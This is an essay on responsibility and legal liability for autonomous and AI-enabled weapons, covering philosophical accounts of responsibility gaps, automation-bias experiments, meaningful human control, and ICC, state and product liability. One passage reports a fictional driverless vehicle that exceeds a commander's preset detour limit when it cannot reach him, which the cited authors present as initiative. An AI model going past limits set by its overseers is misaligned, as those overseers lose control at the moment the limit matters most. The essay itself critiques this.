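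Kiener (2022) proposes in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* that people can make themselves answerable for a harm, before or after it happens, by declaring that they are. This works much as people give permission by consenting. He limits the proposal to answerability and rejects the idea of accepting liability to blame and punishment in advance. He acknowledges that the proposal may have only a limited effect even on answerability. Kiener's later book (2025) defends "strict moral answerability", which requires people to answer for some harms even if they were not at fault. On that view, a commander might owe the relatives an explanation without having volunteered.

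The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that learning machines create a new responsibility gap. He argues that people's existing ways of holding each other responsible are varied and flexible enough to deal with such machines. Matthias's first Mars vehicle gives this view some support, because nobody was responsible for its loss even though it did not learn.

### A faultless killing

Sparrow's example is a deliberate atrocity, but an accident tests these positions better. Suppose a commander lawfully deploys a thoroughly tested weapon. Because of a fault in its learned recogniser that nobody could have found, the weapon kills a soldier who is trying to surrender.

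| Position | Who is responsible? | Who is to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody, if people could not predict or control the behaviour | Nobody |
| Sparrow | The commander, for the decision to fire, if the weapon is comparable to artillery; perhaps nobody if it truly chooses its targets | Nobody, if this was a rare accident |
| Simpson and Müller | Those who authorised, built or used it | Nobody, if it met the tolerance level |
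| Himmelreich | The commander, for taking the risk | Nobody, unless the decision was reckless or negligent |
| Champagne and Tonkens | Whoever accepted responsibility in advance | The same person |
| Kiener | Whoever takes answerability, before or after | Nobody merely for taking it |

Champagne and Tonkens give the least plausible answer, because they blame someone when nobody did anything wrong. Most of the others agree that nobody is to blame but disagree about who has to answer for what happened. Himmelreich, like Simpson and Müller, has the better case, because somebody did choose to expose people to a weapon that might fail.

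It is not even clear that any blame is missing. Himmelreich defines a gap as arising only if a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. A careful soldier might shoot someone in bad light after honestly and reasonably failing to see that the person was surrendering. Others would ask the soldier to explain but would not assign blame. If the machine's error was just as excusable, people should respond to it in the same way.

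The first death also changes what people can be expected to know. Once investigators have found the fault, anyone who sends out the same weapon without correcting it meets both conditions for blame. But investigators may be unable to find out what happened if the drone has no data link.

In real cases, the people involved are rarely as innocent as in this one. Hawley warned the US Army about Patriot's automatic mode 11 years before the shootdowns. If the investigators of the Zaporizhzhia strike are right, the people who launched the drone controlled where it went and could foresee that civilians might die there, so they seem to meet both conditions for blame. The public lacks evidence of who these people were, but this does not create a responsibility gap.

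### The retribution gap

Even if someone answers for a death, the victim's relatives may want someone to suffer for it. As Himmelreich explains, John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases in which people want to punish someone but can find no culpable wrongdoer. Machines can widen this gap by causing more harms that look like wrongs, though neither the machines nor the people behind them deserve retribution. Unlike a responsibility gap, which depends on who meets the conditions for being responsible, a retribution gap also depends on what people want. The faultless killing could therefore leave a retribution gap even if the commander explained it fully and apologised.

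People may pick a scapegoat, probably the operator closest to the event, or the dead soldier's comrades may take revenge on prisoners. A second post from the Uehiro Centre, *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022), discusses whether people ought to satisfy the desire to blame or overcome it. According to the post, blame can help to defend shared values, so losing it may matter more in some areas than in others. In war, blame helps to uphold the rule that soldiers must not kill those who surrender. But punishing an innocent person would do little to uphold that rule, because soldiers would learn that obeying it does not protect them from punishment.

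### A bar or a cost

Whether a responsibility gap is a reason not to deploy a weapon depends on what is missing. If only blame is missing, because everyone took proper care, the gap is at most a drawback to weigh against the lives the weapon might save. People already accept such gaps with bridges, medicines and artillery, and Sparrow accepts them for accidents.

A lack of answerability is more serious. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, an essay for *Ethics & International Affairs*, Elke Schwarz traces the word "responsibility" to the idea of answering to another person, and argues that this relationship is the foundation of moral responsibility. An army can usually prevent this lack by naming, before launch, the people who will investigate any wrongful death and explain it to the relatives. If it will not, or if the weapon leaves no evidence to investigate, that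 is a strong reason not to use the weapon near people it must not attack.

Gaps in blame may also make armies less careful, since officers who don't expect to be blamed have less reason to demand another month of tests. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that the law might therefore hold someone liable for every wrongful killing, even when no one is morally responsible. This rule would give the people who build and use these weapons a reason to look for faults they could otherwise claim were impossible to find.

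## Commanders and operators who approve what the machine proposes

An army could try to prevent responsibility gaps by requiring a person to approve every attack, so that somebody has chosen it and can answer for it if it turns out to be wrong. But approval makes people responsible only if they had some control over the attack and some knowledge of what it might do, and a person can approve an attack with very little of either.

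### A gun too fast to supervise

Simpson imagines a gun that succeeds Phalanx on warships and is built to stop swarms of drones. It can engage 1,000 targets in five seconds, all within 500 metres of the ship. An operator watches and is in the loop, because the gun fires only while the operator gives approval by holding down a button.

At that rate the gun engages a new target every five milliseconds. People take about a fifth of a second to react to something they see, so the gun would engage about 40 more targets before an operator who noticed a mistake could let go. Simpson concludes that the operator would be only nominally responsible for each strike. A navy might like this arrangement, since it could hold the operator liable for an illegal strike and avoid liability itself. Simpson calls that exploitative, because the operator would have no time to make an informed decision.

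Like Himmelreich's commander, the operator controls whether the weapon puts anyone at risk, but not which object it hits. An operator who sees a lifeboat nearby and keeps pressing is to blame for endangering the people in it, and an officer who switches the gun on in a crowded harbour is likewise to blame for the danger to people there.

Decision-support systems also reduce the human attention that each target receives. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data to identify targets. With 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. The software does much of the targeting work, but each person is responsible for about 100 times as much of the result.

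### Recommendations a commander cannot check

Simpson argues that surprising recommendations erode responsibility in the same way, even if the commander has plenty of time. Officers would normally send infantry into a town, because tanks are vulnerable in narrow streets, but suppose a system recommends sending a tank. It may have calculated that the enemy has almost no infantry there and that a tank could reach a crucial bridge in time. The commander cannot see that calculation, and the plan contradicts the principles officers usually apply, so the commander can judge it only by how reliable the system is in general.

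The people who test and approve the system must establish that reliability. Simpson therefore concludes that a commander who follows the instructions for using it is not to blame if the plan fails, and that responsibility moves to the individuals and institutions that authorise the system and regulate its use. He applies the same reasoning to unsurprising recommendations and to praise, and so predicts a "post-heroic era" in which commanders get little credit for victories.

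However, it may be possible to give commanders a more useful figure than general reliability, namely how often the system is right when they disagree with it. Suppose the system picks the better of two plans 90 per cent of the time and the commander does so 80 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes. Only the system is right in 18 per cent of cases and only the commander in 8 per cent, so they disagree in 26 per cent of cases, and the system is right in only 69 per cent of those. An army could measure this in exercises by asking officers for their own plan before showing them the system's. Simpson points out that a real enemy adapts, so figures from training may not hold in war, but that applies to general reliability too.

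A commander who cannot tell whether a surprising plan will work may still be able to tell whom it endangers. If the tank's route passes a hospital, the commander can see that on a map. Simpson notes that an unusual plan almost always raises the risk to some of the commander's own soldiers while lowering it for others, and somebody has to decide whether that is justified. His argument is therefore a better excuse for a failed attack than for one that kills civilians whose presence was easy to discover.

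### Automation bias

Even people with enough time and information may not use them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice from a machine. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

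Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. These figures combine good advice with bad, so they measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often its advice misled them.

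Kahn and colleagues separated the two by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and comparing them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

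Military training may explain the difference, but the study cannot prove it, because the cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. Judging by the number of rounds analysed, it seems to include every easier round with AI advice, even those in which participants had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

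The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing). Civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were trusting the description. This supports Simpson's view that much of the responsibility lies with whoever tests a system and describes it to its users.

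People deferred far more when they could not check the advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people a rapid series of eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which it was. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer and had to decide whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time and their decision about killing 62 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72 per cent of trials, but when the robot disagreed, only 54 per cent of their final answers were right.

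The experiment shows that a machine with no proven record can change people's decisions to kill, at least in a simulation. The result is not clear evidence of automation bias, because the participants knew nothing about the robot's record and their average confidence in their first answers was only 55 out of 100. Someone that unsure might reasonably defer to a partner that seemed competent.

Advice can change moral judgments as well. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets did three months of command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced an imaginary dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice, in which sacrificing all the civilians led to the fewest deaths. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets changed their answer, and 28 of those changed it again when the adviser recommended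 protecting civilians. The robot and the human were equally persuasive. The study had no comparison group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because the researchers asked again.

More accurate machines may make human checks less effective. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose 10 of every 100 targets a system proposes are wrong, and its operator catches half of those. Engineers then cut the wrong targets to 2 in 100, but the operator has come to trust the system and catches only one in ten of them. Wrongful attacks fall from 5 to 1.8 per 100 proposals, so civilians are safer, but the operator now prevents only 0.2 per 100, down from 5.

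### The moral crumple zone

The operator may still get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

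One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots lost control of an aircraft that could still fly. Many accounts blamed the pilots. Elish argues that automation helped cause their mistakes, partly by leaving them little practice at flying by hand.

In a moral crumple zone, unlike a responsibility gap, people blame somebody, but that person does not meet the conditions for being responsible, and people may overlook others who do. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) argues that soldiers in this position are not responsible for their decisions, because their reduced role has left them without enough understanding of the situation or ability to act on it.

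That does not excuse every operator who approves a mistake. An operator who had ten minutes and a clear video but never watched it is at fault. A fair test is whether a careful person with the same training, time and information would have caught the error. An army could find out by putting known false targets into exercises and counting how many its operators reject. If most operators approve them, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the job.

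### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is the human involvement said to be needed to keep people answerable for a use of force. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four elements that most versions of the idea share: trained and informed operators, a way to intervene in time, a well-tested and predictable system, and a framework of accountability. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general definition with two conditions.

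The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a good reason not to attack arises, the system's behaviour should change. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Both conditions can be met without anyone pressing a button at the moment of attack.

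Habsora, an Israeli system, reportedly uses phone data to propose targets. Suppose a fighter gives his phone to a cousin. Software that follows only the number will now propose the cousin's home, so its proposal no longer tracks the reason for attacking. An analyst can correct this by finding out who is holding the phone, but that requires evidence the software did not use, not a second confirmation of the phone's location.

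Tracing can fail even when dozens of people take part. The officer who approves the target may understand what is at stake but not know how often phones change hands or how the software deals with that. The engineers may know both but not how much civilian harm the officer's rules allow. Then no single person understands enough. The army could fix this by giving the officer the error rates and the training to interpret them.

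An attack may trace back to someone other than the person who approved it. Kahn and colleagues think early reports about Lavender, another Israeli targeting system, were probably wrong to suggest that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. They think its use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, errors those levels allowed would trace back mainly to the commanders.

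### Agents that choose the evidence

Davidovic argues that LLM agents used to combine sensor reports and manage battles cannot meet the demand for human judgment, even if a human makes the final decision. The argument runs as follows:

1. Human judgment is present in a meaningful sense only if it is a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened.
2. The main explanation of why an army struck one target and not another usually lies in the evidence about them and its interpretation.
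3. An LLM agent in this role largely determines which evidence to seek, trust and pass on, and what it means.
4. So human judgment is no longer a key part of the explanation.

In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander thinks that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks an agent to work out which. The agent picks a truck because three cameras recorded a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes. Suppose the commander then attacks the other trucks and kills the hostage. The commander approved the attack, but the agent's inference from the blue patch explains most of what went wrong.

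Davidovic compares such a commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left out a video that proved the person's alibi. The prosecutor signed the charge, but the officer's selection of evidence explains the mistake.

Commanders have always relied on staff to select evidence for them, so relying on a selection cannot be the whole problem. But a human analyst who leaves something out can be asked for the reasons, whereas no person makes that judgment when an agent selects the evidence. The comparison also suggests a remedy, since the prosecutor could have asked for the whole file. A commander can do the same with three camera images and an hour to spare, but not with hundreds of sensors and minutes to decide. Davidovic argues that only another AI system could then check the agent, and people would be judging whether the checker worked rather than whether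 the target was right. The argument is therefore strongest for large, fast operations and weaker for a planned attack on a single building.

Davidovic argues that human judgment during design and testing does not solve the problem either, because the agent's later choices put too much distance between that judgment and the outcome. Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic and argues that governments should instead stop relying on human approval as a main safeguard where it has no real effect, and should develop better tests and limits that do not depend on a language model's interpretation.

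### Control exercised beforehand

Devitt proposes that commanders make their judgments before deployment, when they have time to think, and record them in an advance control directive. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. The commander works through simulated operations with lawyers, engineers and other experts, slowing down the fast ones and speeding up the slow ones. The commander then signs the directive, which sets out where and for which missions the system may act, what risks are acceptable, who is responsible for each function, and what records the system must keep.

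This would suit Simpson's gun. A simulation could stretch its five seconds over an hour, giving the commander more than three seconds to consider each target. If the simulated gun fired at a rescue helicopter, the commander could forbid its use whenever helicopters were nearby. Human judgment would then explain much of what the gun did in battle, as Davidovic's first premise requires, but only if the commander had the relevant facts. Devitt argues that a commander given only part of the information could not be morally responsible for what followed, just as a patient without full information cannot give valid consent.

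Devitt also acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change in ways nobody planned for. Devitt argues that machines differ because engineers can limit what a machine does, and it cannot change its mind or depart from the actions people authorised. That may be true of a gun that follows fixed rules, but not of an LLM agent, which has to interpret the directive.

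Hepworth and colleagues are more willing to let the machine interpret its orders. They want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", based on mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why but letting them decide how. They argue that direct control loses the speed that makes autonomy useful, and fails when an enemy jams the radio link.

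They illustrate this with a fictional driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour. The commander later approves this, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

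Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a good human subordinate would show. It was sensible in this story, but it also meant that the machine exceeded a limit set beforehand when nobody could be consulted, which is when the commander most needed that limit to hold. An armed vehicle with the same freedom might search 7 per cent more ground than its commander had checked for civilians. A human subordinate who exceeded orders could also be asked to justify it and take the blame if it went badly. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the foundations of mission command, does not apply to machines in the same way.

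Controlling an agent beforehand therefore answers Davidovic's argument only for limits that a language model does not interpret. Ordinary software can stop a drone from firing outside a set area, whatever its agent concludes, and the commander who drew the boundary is responsible for where it lies. But an instruction such as "avoid undue risk to civilians" leaves the agent to decide where the limit lies. The commander's signature then shows that someone accepted the risk of using the agent, but not that a person decided whom it would put in danger.

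## Who can be held liable under the law of war

A court cannot convict anyone or award damages solely because a commander signed a document, though the signature may show who accepted a risk. Prosecutors must prove each element of a crime, and claimants each element of a wrong. An autonomous agent makes some of these elements much harder to prove than others.

### Intent and knowledge

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes under the Rome Statute, a treaty of 1998. Russia has not joined it, but the court can try Russians for crimes committed in Ukraine, which has accepted its jurisdiction. Three crimes in the statute might fit the Zaporizhzhia strike:

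1. Attacking civilians. The accused directed an attack at civilians who were taking no direct part in hostilities, and intended them to be its object.
2. Attacking civilian objects. The accused directed an attack at property that was not a military objective, and intended that property to be its object.
3. Causing excessive harm. The accused launched an attack knowing that the harm to civilians or their property would be clearly excessive in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated.

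Article 30 of the statute defines the mental element of these crimes, unless another provision sets a different one. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They have knowledge of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists.

Liability for an autonomous weapon's attacks is difficult to establish because the person who launches it may not know what it will attack. Suppose the earlier hypothetical drone, which wrongly marks 1 per cent of civilian vehicles as military, makes its errors independently. If its operator knows the error rate and sends it past 2,000 civilian vehicles, it is practically certain to attack at least one, so the operator is aware that this will happen. If the drone will pass only 20, the chance is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰), and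 the operator is aware only that it might happen. Even in the first case, the operator could argue that the civilians were hit by mistake and were never the object of the attack. The prosecutor would then have to rely on the crime of excessive harm.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if a weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it, because intent has to relate to a specific attack. He asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, but a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone did to prove the second crime. If the investigators are right that the operators themselves chose the station and its propane tanks, it hardly matters how the software would have picked out one tank. The outcome depends on what the operators knew about the station. If they knew that it had no military use, they intended to attack a civilian object. If they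 honestly believed that the Ukrainian army refuelled there, the second charge fails, and the third depends on how many civilians they expected to be present and what they hoped to gain. Their orders and messages might settle both points.

In 2024, the ICC issued arrest warrants for Russian officers over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. The charges include both attacking civilian objects and causing excessive harm.

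### The dispute over recklessness

A reckless person sees a serious risk and takes it without justification. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 30 of the Rome Statute ever covers this. The words "will occur" suggest that it does not, and the states that negotiated the statute dropped a draft provision on recklessness. In 2007, at an early stage of the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, ICC judges held that foreseeing a possible result and accepting it could satisfy Article 30. Other judges rejected this in 2009, in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, and in 2014 the court's Appeals Chamber set the standard at "virtual certainty".

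The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower standard than the International Criminal Court (ICC). In 2003 it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo, and held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. It relied on the wording of Additional Protocol I, which differs from that of the Rome Statute. National courts can also apply their own definitions of war crimes, so they might convict an operator whom the ICC would acquit.

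Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, examined the crime of attacking civilians in a 2021 article in the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*. People who use autonomous weapons will more often take a risk of hitting civilians than aim at them. A court can convict them if the crime covers such risk-taking, but most will escape conviction if it requires virtual certainty that civilians will be hit. Under that stricter requirement, a court could not convict the operator in the example above, whose drone had an 18 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle. States could close this gap by amending the definition of the crime, without banning any weapon.

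But a lower standard could criminalize lawful attacks, since pilots and gunners also knowingly put civilians at risk, which the law allows within the limits of proportionality and precautions. A crime of recklessness would have to cover only unjustified risks, and judges would need the weapon's test results to identify them. For Zaporizhzhia, they would need the records of earlier flights. Launching six drones into a city looks reckless if the operators knew that the drones had often hit buildings, but the case is weaker if they had seen only successful tests.

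### Command responsibility

A commander can be guilty of other people's crimes under Article 28 of the Rome Statute. The prosecutor must prove that forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime, and that it resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly. The commander must have known, or "should have known" in the circumstances, that the forces were committing the crime or about to commit it. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crime, or to refer it to the authorities. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than "virtual certainty", so Article 28 seems a promising way to hold careless commanders liable.

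Command responsibility is hard to apply to an autonomous agent because the agent is not plainly a subordinate. The word "forces" ordinarily refers to people, and the ICC can try only human beings. Even if judges stretched the word to include a drone, the drone could not commit a crime, because it has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense. A commander also could not refer it to a prosecutor. If no human subordinate committed a crime, the commander has nothing to be responsible for. *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, makes this argument.

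Article 28 applies in the usual way if the drone's human operators committed the crime. It would apply in Zaporizhzhia if the operators knowingly attacked a civilian petrol station and their commander knew, or should have known, and did nothing. The case would therefore depend on the operators' own guilt and on what reports reached their commander.

How much a commander has to know is also disputed. Matt Scherer, writing for the Future of Life Institute, argues that the officer must have had information indicating that this type of violation was likely, or at least a significant risk, and that foreseeability alone is not enough. He imagines a weapon that fought in the Caucasus, where snipers often used houses with certain features. In Sana'a, Yemen, it fires at a similar house and kills ten civilians. A soldier who knew the area would have realised that glare from a nearby glass building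 made the house a poor position for a sniper. Unlike two howitzers of the same model, two of these weapons can differ in what they have learned, so the officers would have needed both training on the model and knowledge of what this particular unit had learned to anticipate the mistake.

Chris Jenks, a law professor writing for the Lieber Institute at West Point, uses reasonable foreseeability as the test. In one example, a crewed aircraft and an AI-enabled one each mistake a school for an enemy command post. The same commander sends both out again, and they keep attacking the wrong buildings. Jenks thinks the commander could be criminally liable once the errors were foreseeable and he could have stopped them. But Jenks does not address the problem that the AI-enabled aircraft has no human subordinate whose crime the commander could be held responsible for. A prosecutor might avoid that problem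 by charging the commander with committing the crime himself. If he knows that the software takes schools for command posts and still sends it over a school, he is aware of what will happen.

Before a weapon makes its first mistake, a commander usually has less reason to doubt it. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that commanders may assume that weapons issued by their state are lawful when used within the limits set out in the instructions. That shifts attention to whoever tested and approved the weapon. Jenks discusses the lawyer Geoff Corn's idea of "procurement or acquisition accountability", under which testers would be criminally liable if they knew or should have known of a dangerous behaviour and could have limited it but did not. Testers usually fall outside Article 28 because they do not command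 the troops who later use the weapon. Such liability might also make them reluctant to approve any weapon, including one that would have spared civilians.

### The responsibility of the state

A state is responsible under international law for conduct that is attributable to it and violates one of its international obligations. These general rules, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, do not require proof that anyone intended the violation. Additional Protocol I, to which Russia is a party, makes a state responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation "if the case demands".

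Autonomy does little to complicate attributing an attack to a state. Although a drone is not a member of the armed forces, the soldiers who launch it are, and launching it is their act. It is harder to establish that the state breached the law. The duty to verify a target, for example, requires soldiers to do only what is feasible. If they did everything feasible and an undetectable fault sent the weapon into a school, there may be no breach, although lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake excuses a state that hits a civilian object.

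The ICRC interprets the law as requiring users to assess an autonomous weapon's possible strikes before launch. Because they don't know which target it will strike, they must assess every strike it might make across the whole area and time in which it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes before it strikes. On that reading, a state breaches its obligations if its soldiers skip the assessment, even if the weapon then hits a lawful target, such as a tank.

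State responsibility is probably the strongest basis for a claim over Zaporizhzhia. A claimant would have to show that Russian forces launched the drone. They would also have to show either that the station was not a military objective, or that the attackers took too few precautions or expected excessive civilian harm. They would not have to identify the operator or prove what that person was thinking. The main missing fact is again whether the station had any military use.

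Collecting on such a claim would be harder than winning it. Courts in other countries generally cannot hear claims against a state over what its armed forces did in a war. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in 2012, when it ruled for Germany against Italy over claims by victims of Nazi crimes. The families in Zaporizhzhia can file a claim with the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023 for losses caused by Russia's unlawful acts. But the register only records claims and cannot make Russia pay them.

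### Suing the makers

Victims can also try to sue the companies that built the weapon. In a typical product liability claim, they must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. In a negligence claim, they must prove that the company failed to take the care it owed them.

Both claims are hard to apply to a weapon that learns. A weapon is meant to kill, so a court would need a standard for how often it may kill the wrong people before it counts as defective, and no such standard exists. The maker can also argue that it could not have foreseen what the weapon would learn after the sale. Scherer explains that this used to be a strong defence in American law, because a defendant's conduct did not count as the "legal cause" of a harm the defendant could not foresee. Many states have since dropped this rule and ask more generally whether the defendant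 created or increased the risk. Under that test, a company that sold a learning weapon would find it harder to avoid liability.

In the United States, claims over weapons often fail before a court considers their merits. After the warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. American law bars claims against the government over combat, and the court held that allowing suits against the contractors would impose a duty of care that Congress had meant to exclude.

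The Supreme Court gave contractors a second defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. This defence might be weaker for a learned recogniser, since no specification describes exactly what it will treat as a target.

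A product liability claim over the Zaporizhzhia strike would be weak because it is hard to blame the deaths on a defect. The drone apparently went wrong when it hit a building, but if it had worked perfectly it would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station and might have killed more people. Nvidia's computing module seems to have worked as designed, so a claim against Nvidia would have to allege that the company was careless about who bought it. That claim would depend on how the module reached Russia and what Nvidia knew about that trade.

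### Does existing law leave a gap?

Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law and former US Air Force lawyer, argued in 2013 that existing law is adequate. He reasoned that a human can still be responsible for an engagement in which no human takes part, because people decide how to program the weapon and whether to use it. In his view, a person who programs it to commit war crimes is accountable for them, as is a superior who knew or should have known and did nothing. As Castellanos-Jankiewicz summarises the position, those who deploy a weapon also remain responsible for the precautions the law requires.

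*Mind the Gap* accepts that a court could convict someone who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to kill civilians. It focuses on unlawful killings that nobody intended or could have foreseen. In these cases, the operator lacks intent, and the commander has no subordinate who committed a crime. Military immunity and the cost of suing a manufacturer in a distant country hinder victims' civil claims. The report concludes that a ban on fully autonomous weapons is the only adequate solution.

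Schmitt's side can reply that human soldiers also cause harm for which nobody is criminally liable. Jenks notes that the law of war gives victims no remedy for lawful collateral damage, and that investigators often cannot establish who was responsible for an incident. He argues that nobody would be liable for an AI system's first error if it was not reasonably foreseeable, just as with an unforeseeable human error. He suggests that people uncomfortable with that result need to explain why.

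One possible reason is scale. A soldier's honest mistake usually happens once, but the same fault in 1,000 drones can cause many deaths before anyone notices. Even if every individual acquittal were correct, the total number of deaths might still be unacceptable. Another is the difficulty of getting evidence. Boothby points out that people can usually identify and learn from a human error, whereas with AI it may be impossible to find out in time, or at all, what went wrong. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes the same problem with drones that fly without a data link. In such cases, somebody may well have committed a crime that prosecutors cannot prove.

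Schmitt is right about decisions to deploy, which *Mind the Gap* treats too lightly. The Zaporizhzhia operators could be guilty of attacking a civilian object even if they knew nothing about how the drone's software worked. But his argument does not help much when people take a serious risk that falls short of virtual certainty, or when weapons leave no evidence. The critics are right that criminal law has a gap in those two situations.

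### War torts

In *War Torts*, published in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* in 2016, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should pay for some of the harm for which no one can be held criminally liable. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon might destroy a village or sink a cruise ship even though no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. She would make the state strictly liable for such serious violations of IHL, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was at fault. War crimes would remain a separate category, for people who acted wilfully. In a 2022 article, she extended the idea to lawful acts, involving any kind of weapon, that harm civilians.

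If this rule applied to the faultless weapon that destroys a school, the families would have to prove whose weapon it was and what harm it did, but they would not need its source code or test results. The state would pay for every such error, including those it could not have prevented, so it would save money with any test or limit that cost less than the compensation for the deaths it avoided.

States have sometimes paid in this way without accepting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner, at $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. Those payments followed eight years of dispute and a case at the International Court of Justice, whereas a system of war torts would make payment a duty.

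*Mind the Gap* had already objected that no-fault compensation is not accountability, because it neither punishes anyone nor shows that justice has been done. That is true, but when an undetectable defect kills people, there is nobody to punish, and at present their families may get no money either. The objection would matter more if states used payments to avoid prosecutions. Crootof's proposal would keep payments and prosecutions separate, though a government that had paid might find it easier to drop an investigation.

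A rich state might also treat the payment as a price for killing, and decide that $300,000 per death was cheap compared with the cost of a slower campaign. Higher payments would reduce this danger but make states less likely to join. The states that joined would probably be those that already take the most care, while Russia, for example, would have little reason to join.

If the 2016 version applies only to autonomous weapons, a state could avoid strict liability by sending a human crew, even if the crew would kill more civilians. The 2022 version removes that incentive by covering every weapon, but it would cost states far more and make them pay for attacks that the law permits. Some states might then refuse to help defend an ally. Under either version, if no state acknowledged a drone strike, claimants would still have to prove who launched the drone.

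### The UN group's provisions on accountability

The UN expert group in Geneva, the CCW GGE on LAWS, took a more cautious approach in its December 2025 draft, which was the starting point for its 2026 sessions. Under the draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable for their decisions about these weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States would have to ensure individual accountability, partly by keeping the weapons under a responsible chain of human command. They should provide understandable controls, instructions and training. They would also have to take steps to suppress violations and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that might have broken the law.

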